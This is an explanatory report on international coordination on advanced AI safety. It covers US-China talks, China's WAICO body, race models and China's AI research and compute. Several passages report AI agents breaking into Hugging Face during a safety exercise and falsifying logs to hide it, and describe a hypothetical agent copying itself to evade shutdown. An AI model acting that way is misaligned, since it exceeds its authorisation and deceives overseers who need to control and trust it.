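# International coordination on advanced AI safety: China's role and the case for a multilateral approach

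## The terms, the parties and what a leading role would mean

International coordination on AI safety is the effort by governments, companies and international bodies to jointly manage the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest systems, but an accident or attack involving one of those systems can harm people in any country, including those whose governments have no say over the developers. In July 2026 China founded an intergovernmental body for the subject, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Whether that makes China a leader in AI safety depends on what "leading" means, and on several other terms that the governments involved use differently.

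### Frontier AI and superintelligence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report is the second in a series that governments initiated at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic released in mid-2026, is an example. The most capable models change over time, so a rule for frontier models needs a threshold, and the American and Chinese governments have not announced a common one. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the two sides to begin with "what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial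 intelligence talks in September*.

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, including ordinary chatbots. It adopted the term after President Donald Trump posted that he disliked the term AI.

After the September summit between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the American term. The spelling does not reliably show what a speaker means. In *US, China leaders agree on human control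 of military SI*, from the US government's international broadcaster, VOA, Trump calls superintelligence "almost completely good", meaning the whole technology, while Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, wants to ban "artificial superintelligence", meaning the systems it may eventually lead to.

### Loss of control and misuse

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. For example, a system might copy itself to other computers and keep running after its developer tries to shut it down. This severe form is hypothetical, and experts disagree about whether it is plausible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a wider definition from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: humans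 "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition applies even if the ability would be easy to regain.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed the literature and found definitions of loss of control too diverse to yield a single clear one. Some of the variety comes from disagreement over how serious an event must be to count. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, so even a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails technically qualifies as a mild case.

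An incident in 2026 falls somewhere between the extremes. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. The incident does not appear to meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, since nothing suggests that people permanently lost the ability to stop the agents. It fits the European wording much better. In February, before the break-in, Bengio and colleagues had judged that existing systems showed only early signs of the abilities needed for a severe loss of control.

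Researchers also distinguish between active and passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes the passive kind as people handing over important decisions because competitors do so or because they trust AI too much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gave VOA the military example of commanders under wartime pressure coming to rely on a machine's recommendations.

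Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example to build a biological weapon or hack a power grid. An accident and an attack can look alike to a foreign government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how the American or Chinese government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into either country's sensitive infrastructure. The Straits Times cites his argument in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

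### Four depths of coordination

Governments can work together on these dangers at four depths, each more demanding than the one before.

Exchanging information is the least demanding form of coordination. One government tells another about an accident, an attack or its own view of a risk, and both remain free to act as they choose. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is an example. Even this takes preparation. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

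Sharing standards and tests goes further, because the parties then measure danger in the same way. If American and Chinese laboratories ran the same test of whether a model helps an amateur to make a pathogen, each side could interpret the other's results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lays groundwork for this. Its priorities include system evaluations, the assessment of loss-of-control risk and secure infrastructure for running evaluations. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected to "exchange best practices" with China for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. That is less than a common test, because each side could learn about the other's practices without changing its own.

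With a political commitment, a government states publicly what it will or will not do, but accepts no legal duty and no inspection. Trump and Xi came close to one in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported more loosely that Xi had urged the two countries to work together so that AI "remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both versions. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, so for now its wording depends on the account.

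Binding limits that others can check are the most demanding form. A state might accept a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train one model, and let foreign inspectors or instruments confirm that its companies stay below it. Turning a promise like the Shenzhen understanding into such a limit would take much more work. The governments would have to decide which operations count as major military actions and how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

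A dishonest partner can do more harm as cooperation deepens. A government that receives a misleading incident report is not much worse off than one that receives none, so verification hardly matters at the shallowest level. But a government that holds back its own developers while a rival secretly continues may lose a technological lead, which makes verification the central problem at the deepest level.

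Bilateral coordination takes place between two states, and multilateral coordination among many states under common rules. The US-China dialogue is bilateral and WAICO is multilateral, but a multilateral group need not be open to everyone. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that in November the United States and nine partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from theft and smuggling. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. The US State Department said at the initiative's launch that it was not meant to isolate any one country. Asked about the new declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

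### The parties

The two governments come first because they have authority over the companies that matter most. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng have led the talks, which in September produced a proposal for the governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). It is unusual for economic officials to handle a safety question, and it means that the same people also negotiate over trade.

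The leading developers in the United States include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and those in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. These companies run the models and usually learn of a failure before any ministry does. Governments sign treaties, but a treaty would have to change what these companies do. Governments can also influence them informally. The Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, the Washington Examiner reported.

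The United Nations has the widest membership and its own scientific panel on AI, but no authority over any frontier developer. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, attended WAICO's launch and said there that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Trump, by contrast, has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

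The European Union has less technical strength but a large market and a law, the AI Act. Bengio and colleagues note that American companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Both powers court the EU. It has joined Pax Silica, and China has invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, an Azerbaijani report citing a Brussels news site.

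Other states matter as hosts, suppliers and potential victims. Britain's AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and more than 30 countries and organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States.

### Five tests of a leading role

"A leading role" can mean at least five different things, and it is worth testing for each separately.

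The most familiar source of influence is technical and scientific weight. An agreement on frontier AI would be clearly incomplete without a country that has near-frontier models, so such a country has influence whether or not its diplomats are persuasive. China's position is strong but not equal to that of the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that evaluations over the past year consistently place Chinese models months behind American ones, although many people in Washington describe China as catching up or even winning. Expertise in safety is a separate asset, and two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are among the senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report.

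A leader should also have rules that bind its own frontier developers. Without them, a government cannot deliver what it promises abroad and may not even know that an incident has happened. The rules should address the dangers at issue, since a state may regulate AI companies closely for political censorship and still have no rule about a model that escapes its operators' control.

A leading role also requires the capacity to build bodies that others join. China brought 29 founding members, including itself, into WAICO, which is a diplomatic achievement, but none of them came from the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. The American-led Pax Silica has attracted several of the countries that WAICO lacks, but it deals with supply-chain security, and membership is weak evidence of whether a country would follow the United States on safety.

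Bringing in the other main power, the United States, is harder still. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) says that hopes for any global approach to safety depend on the two countries working together, so a body without one of them can coordinate its members and still miss much of the danger. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reported that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, publicly invited the United States to join WAICO shortly before the Shenzhen summit. An invitation is easy to make, and this one would count for more if China offered terms that an American administration could accept.

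The last test is whether a government is willing to accept outside checks, in which foreigners or an international body confirm that its companies and agencies are keeping to an agreement. This is the most revealing of the five tests because a government can pass the other four while giving up very little.

A state can do well on some of these tests and badly on others because they depend on different things. Building strong models takes laboratories, chips and money. Domestic rules depend on political will, and a new organisation's membership depends on what it offers those who join. The EU, for example, has binding law but does not lead in models, while the United States has the strongest models and a president who rejects international regulation. Success on one test can also make another harder to pass. A country that guards its technical lead has reasons to keep inspectors out, and a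 great power that founds and hosts an international body may deter its rival from joining.

### Early December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI risk and have agreed in principle to warn each other of serious incidents, though VOA reported in mid-November that the mechanism was not yet operational. WAICO exists and is seeking members, but neither the United States nor any EU country has joined. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a binding limit on frontier AI that the other could check.

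## Why the risks of superintelligence are said to need collective control

The argument for governing superintelligence collectively has four premises. Harm from a serious failure would cross borders. The company or country that built the system would bear only part of that harm. Rivalry rewards developers who cut safety work to move faster. If one state holds back alone, the danger remains because the others carry on. If all four are true, governments acting sensibly in their own interests can cause a disaster none of them wants, and they can avoid it only by holding back together. Superintelligence is used here in the researchers' sense, which is narrower than the US government's.

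### Testing the premises

The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 stated that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) quotes those words and argues that a shared instinct for self-preservation could lead even rivals to negotiate.

The case for collective control is strongest for harms that spread by themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that a pathogen replicates, so a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster, and that an AI agent outside anyone's control might copy itself into scattered data centres. (Dan Hendrycks is a safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former head of Google and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.) People also count job losses and discriminatory algorithms among the risks of AI,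 but a government can largely deal with these at home, so the case for collective control is weaker.

When AI causes ordinary damage, its developer clearly bears only part of the harm. A company that sells a model keeps the revenue, while a hospital abroad that loses its records to an attack using that model pays for the repairs. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes this as a general feature of new technologies, which often bring private benefits and widely distributed risks. The point is less obvious for human extinction, because the developers would die too and so have a selfish reason to be careful. But a government that considers only the benefits and dangers to its own citizens will still accept more risk than the world as a whole should, because it ignores the danger to everyone else.

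Most formal models assume that rivalry rewards cutting safety, though this is partly an empirical question. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests the assumption. Players raced for at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of stopping after each further round, so nobody knew how long the race would last. Risky moves brought faster progress but increased a danger that only the player making them faced. Falling behind still led players to develop unsafely. The experiment supports the assumption for individuals in a game, but a government with advisers and a military may behave differently.

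Rivals don't always behave this way. In the model in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up with the leader, if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. But Hendrycks and colleagues fear that great-power officials in an AI race would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. This historical analogy shows only that the same kind of official can apply very different standards.

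The last premise concerns what one state can achieve alone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop, while safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one worked case, the leader slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The leader gains a short safe period but loses its lead, and it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced.

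When the risk of disaster is higher, the comparison reverses, and the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. The premise is right that the danger remains, but it would be wrong to conclude that restraint by one side is always useless. It can provide more time, which is also part of the argument for keeping a large American lead.

### A two-state example

An example with invented numbers, which are not estimates, shows how the premises fit together. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5. If one races alone and succeeds, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race and nothing goes wrong, either may come first, so each gets 5 on average. If there is a catastrophe, both get −90, whoever caused it.

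Let p be the chance that a lone racer causes a catastrophe. The racer's expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p. If it and its rival both held back, it would get 5. Holding back is therefore the best reply to a rival's restraint only if p is at least 5%.

If q is the chance of catastrophe when both states race, each has an expected payoff of 5(1 − q) − 90q, or 5 − 95q. A state that holds back while the other races has an expected payoff of −90p, since it shares in the catastrophe and gets nothing from success. The table gives one state's payoff at two levels of risk.

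| What the two states do | Risk 2% alone, 3% if both race | Risk 10% alone, 12% if both race |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 8 | 0 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −1.8 | −9 |
| Both race | 2.15 | −6.4 |

At the lower risk, each state gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 rather than 5 if the rival holds back, and 2.15 rather than −1.8 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2.15 each, although both would have got 5 by holding back. A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each state would gain by breaking it even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

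At the higher risk, racing against a rival that holds back brings 0 and holding back brings 5, so neither state has a reason to break a bargain that the other is keeping. But if the rival races, racing is slightly less bad than holding back (−6.4 against −9). The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which both states hold back or both race, because neither state can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a trust dilemma.

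The example also quantifies the harm that a racer ignores. The two states together get 10 if both hold back and 10 − 190p if only one races, where p is the risk of catastrophe. Any risk above zero therefore leaves the pair worse off, but the racer itself still gains as long as the risk is below 5%. Counting third countries, which would suffer in the catastrophe and share none of the gains, would make the total loss larger.

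A state that puts the risks at 10% and 12% does better to hold back if it thinks there is at least a 34% chance that its rival will do the same. At 6% and 7%, it needs to be about 79% sure. The more dangerous both sides believe the race to be, the less they have to trust each other, but both must believe the risks are high. If one government puts them at 2% and 3%, it will race regardless, and a rival that puts them at 10% and 12% will race too if it expects this.

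The better choice also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If its entry raised the risk from 10% to 15%, rather than 12%, it would do better to stand aside even if its rival raced.

### What the two sides believe

Scholars disagree about whether the United States and China face a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that they face a trust dilemma, because a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that states should prefer mutual restraint even out of self-interest. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND instead refer to a prisoner's dilemma in the title of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root (2026), also at RAND, found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accounting for risks that build up over time, such as misuse or proliferation, could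 create conditions for cooperation. Much of the dispute depends on how bad and how likely each author thinks a catastrophe would be.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when two states would race to develop AI and when they would pause. Pausing carries no risk of catastrophe, while racing carries a 15% risk if the state wins. The harm from losing control is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely. There are four possible outcomes, depending on the size of that harm and how far one state is ahead of the other. Both states pause regardless of what the other does if the harm is very large, and both race if it is small. In between, there are cases where both would pause if each trusted the other, and cases where the frontrunner pauses out of caution but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

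Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for pausing in a winner-takes-all contest between equally capable states, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A mutual pause becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state to pause while its rival races, losing control has to be nearly 9 times as bad. In the wide range between these thresholds, the outcome depends on trust. If second place is less disastrous, with the winner's advantage at 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 6.

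These results deserve some caution because the preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The 15% figure comes from surveys of researchers whose answers vary widely. The model also assumes a catastrophe would be equally bad for both states, so it leaves out the disagreement that caused the harm in the two-state example.

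Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, citing open letters, polls and official action as evidence. The official action dates mainly from 2023 and 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. Since then, signals from the United States have been mixed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Greminger quotes Trump as saying in July that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period".

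Zeng Yi has argued for years that the world should slow down. He is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", consists of excerpts from an interview with Zeng, though people often cite it as his essay. Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, conducted the interview.

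Zeng starts from the problem of controlling a superintelligence, which he expects to develop its own consciousness and to think in ways that people often cannot follow. Given its abilities, even a slight difference between its goals and human values could cause a catastrophe. Developers now shape models largely by training them on people's judgements of their answers, and he doubts that this will work on a system cleverer than its judges. He would prefer systems that develop their own empathy and altruism, and says that developers should not lower safety guardrails out of fear that they weaken a model.

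He says one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for all of humanity will take global collaboration. He wants an effective international institution to support this, and believes the countries with the most advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. Those countries would include the United States and China.

The case for collective control does not depend on Zeng's claim about consciousness, since a system without awareness could still pursue the wrong goal very capably. The main gap in his argument is that he says humanity must prevent an arms race but gives no reason why a government that expects its rival to race should hold back. It would also be hard to verify that a foreign model had acquired a conscience.

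The interview is more useful as evidence of what a Chinese audience can hear. A commentator from the party's newspaper conducted it, although China Daily notes that the views are not necessarily its own. Zeng's position is not new. He signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and told 沈 (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*, that six months would not be enough to think the risks through. In April 2026, he joined a panel on the dangers of runaway AI at the invitation of the American senator Bernie Sanders (Wong, 2026).

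A scientist may not share their government's view of the danger, and governments have reasons to describe it differently. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argues that defining AI risk has become a contest between states. In her account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models puts American companies at the centre of both the problem and the solution, while China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. If she is right, more evidence of danger may not bring the two governments' estimates together as quickly as the payoff table requires.

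### Whether rivals should know more about each other

An early and influential model gives a reason to doubt that openness would solve the problem of trust. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

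A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when the parameter μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can overtake a more skilled rival by taking more risk.

Armstrong and colleagues then calculate how much safety each team chooses when all teams are making their best replies to one another, under three states of knowledge. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, all choose s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows every team's capability, the leading team sets its safety at Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. This is the highest level at which the runner-up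 gains nothing by taking still greater risks to win.

When enmity is at its maximum and μ is 2, the formulas give a zero chance of disaster with two teams if neither knows any team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if all capabilities are public. With five teams, the chances are 60%, 67% and 67%. Halving the enmity cuts the two-team chance when capabilities are public from 42% to 23%.

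More teams raise the danger because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. With five teams, each has a one-in-five chance, so the expected benefit of being careful is small, while the advantage from skimping on safety stays the same. When teams know each other's capabilities, a larger field also tends to leave the leader with a closer rival. But if teams know only their own capability and skill counts for a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

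Knowledge raises the danger because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions it would have kept if it hadn't known. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement would need.

Later work is less pessimistic. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that when capabilities are revealed, states may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and compete harder. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarizes this research as showing that publishing capabilities reduces risk except in a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory. But many people in both capitals would describe the present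 race in roughly those terms.

Fudenberg and Koh favour transparency because hidden progress weakens the restraint that rivals place on each other. The 2013 model could not capture this, because each team in it chooses a level of safety and cannot respond to what rivals do afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms act over time, so each can respond if the other speeds up, and the prospect of that response restrains both. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, a firm that keeps its internal models secret for six months can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices.

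The effect of such a delay depends on the risk of disaster. Joint restraint fails when the risk is low, however open the firms are, and can survive any delay when the risk is high. In the middle range, where both racing and restraint are possible, restraint lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators work inside the companies and report on models before release. They built the model for firms but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

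Transparency helps most when it shows whether a rival is keeping to an agreed pace while the other side can still respond. Without an agreement, a published ranking of who is ahead could lead two close competitors to speed up. In practice, information about compliance is hard to separate from information about capability, because a report on a training run reveals both. This is one reason compliance checks need careful design.

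### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a pause would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from trying to build superintelligence. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so the state would sabotage the project before it was finished. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

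The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage and move on to covert interference, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It would then launch open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, followed by missile strikes and finally hostilities unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a developer could not easily escape sabotage by building underground, which would take three to five times as long and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff. This deterrence would need no treaty, and they consider it already the default.

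Deterrence through threats of sabotage is a serious alternative to coordination because it works without trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that it invites military escalation. If companies became good at resisting cyberattacks, the threat would rest on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. They also expect sabotage to slow AI progress but not permanently halt it. Still, they think deterrence could be especially important if a catastrophe looked imminent.

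The precautions Hendrycks and colleagues propose further weaken the contrast between sabotage and agreement. They want each side to understand the other's escalation steps, and they call for formal understandings against fortifying data centres and for inspections to separate dangerous projects from everyday AI services. Most of these precautions need Washington and Beijing to coordinate. A state that cannot carry out sabotage would also have no say, and would have to hope that the two governments judged the danger correctly. The threat of sabotage may be useful in making inspection more attractive, but it is a poor reason to do without inspection.

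### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question the danger itself. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that its effects will be large but will take decades to spread, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and that people can remain in control throughout. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who may build powerful models.

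A related policy does not depend on their forecast. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience over limits on the pace of progress, but they take very advanced AI seriously and want the United States to be ready for whatever course it takes.

In the two-state example, the normal-technology view implies that both risks are close to zero. States would then gain little from restraint, so if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is no case for binding limits on superintelligence. Governments would still have reason to warn each other of accidents and share testing methods, since ordinary technologies such as aircraft also cause accidents across borders.

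Slow adoption limits AI's effect on an economy, but some dangers arise before anyone adopts the technology. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a safety exercise. A defender of the normal-technology view could fairly answer that people contained this break-in and that better security is the obvious remedy. The two camps disagree about whether that answer would also hold for much more capable systems, and resilience is a weak answer to a catastrophe from which there is no recovery.

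### Who controls the controllers

An authority strong enough to stop a company from training a dangerous model could also use that power for other ends. Governments might suppress competitors or critics in the name of safety, and established companies might welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Fudenberg and Koh note the warning that intervention could mainly protect the profits of incumbent firms. Armstrong and colleagues add to the worry by recommending that groups be encouraged to merge. Having fewer teams reduces the danger in most of the cases in their race model, but it also leaves control of the technology with fewer groups.

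Supporters of collective control can reply that an unrestrained race also concentrates power, and with less accountability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with sole possession of superintelligence could impose its terms on the world and use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian regime permanent. Shared limits do not require a single developer or a world regulator. Dong prefers several competing models of governance, each informed and checked by the others. Greminger supports a light framework in which states would agree on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and a collective response. Such arrangements leave less room for abuse, but they would be less effective at stopping a developer whose government refused to cooperate.

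Limits can also entrench power by preserving the ranking of countries at the time the limits begin. China, which has the weaker models, has more reason to object to this than the United States. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader can share other discoveries in exchange for the laggard giving up one kind of technology. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* reports that the leader has an incentive to offer this only if the two are not too close in capability. Chinese models are just months behind American ones, so the two countries may already be too close.

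## China's strength in AI research and models

China publishes more AI research than any other country and can now staff a leading laboratory largely with people who never worked abroad. But it has far less computing power than the United States, and its best models are still some months behind. The size of that gap depends on the task and on how researchers measure it.

### Papers and patents

In 2024 China accounted for 17.8% of the world's AI papers and 20.6% of citations to them, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The American shares were 7.3% and 12.6%. The United States still had more of the year's 100 most-cited papers, 46 to China's 41, but in 2021 it had led by 64 to 33.

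These shares are rough. The survey covers only papers in English, which probably understates China's output, and it could not assign 39% of the 2024 papers to any country. A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each. Papers are also a poor guide to what frontier companies know. Companies built more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, but only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024 came from companies working without outside partners. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how they trained several of their largest systems.

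Patents show a similar split between volume and influence. China received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, but American patents receive 52% of the citations in later patents, compared with 30% for Chinese patents. The United States also produces more notable models. Stanford HAI counts 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, while the web edition of the same chapter, *Research and Development*, gives 59 and 35, probably because the underlying database keeps growing. The ratio is about five to three in both editions.

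### Researchers

Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among authors at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, followed by Google, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers now work in China. Nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with around 30% in the West, so a headcount overstates China's current experience, though its strength may grow as these students graduate.

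American AI also depends on people who studied in China. They made up 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022, according to a Paulson Institute study cited by KrASIA. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes American strength in AI as enduring and "built on Chinese talent". Most of these researchers seem to stay. Sheehan followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American organisations and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. KrASIA reported that by 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere.

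That sample leaves out everyone who never went abroad, and they matter more now than they did in 2019. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, traced the 356 researchers named on the seven main papers from DeepSeek, the company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. More than half had never held an affiliation outside China, and most of those who trained in the United States had gone home.

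Stanford HAI says the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but the dataset behind this claim excludes China. The same data show that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

### Computing power

The American lead is clearest in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit), according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

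Analysts convert a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. This measure can overstate the performance of a chip with weaker software or slower links to other chips. This matters for China because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that this ranking uses rated performance, which may differ from performance in practice.

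Smuggling makes China's total compute less certain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute. American export rules also generally allow Chinese customers to rent foreign data centres, which the estimate excludes, so Chinese developers can use more compute than is located in China.

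China's share of the world's AI compute also depends on how it is measured. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11% by electrical power, while Epoch AI found 15% in May 2025 when it counted only large clusters of chips. The difference between 15% and 10% therefore doesn't show that China's share fell.

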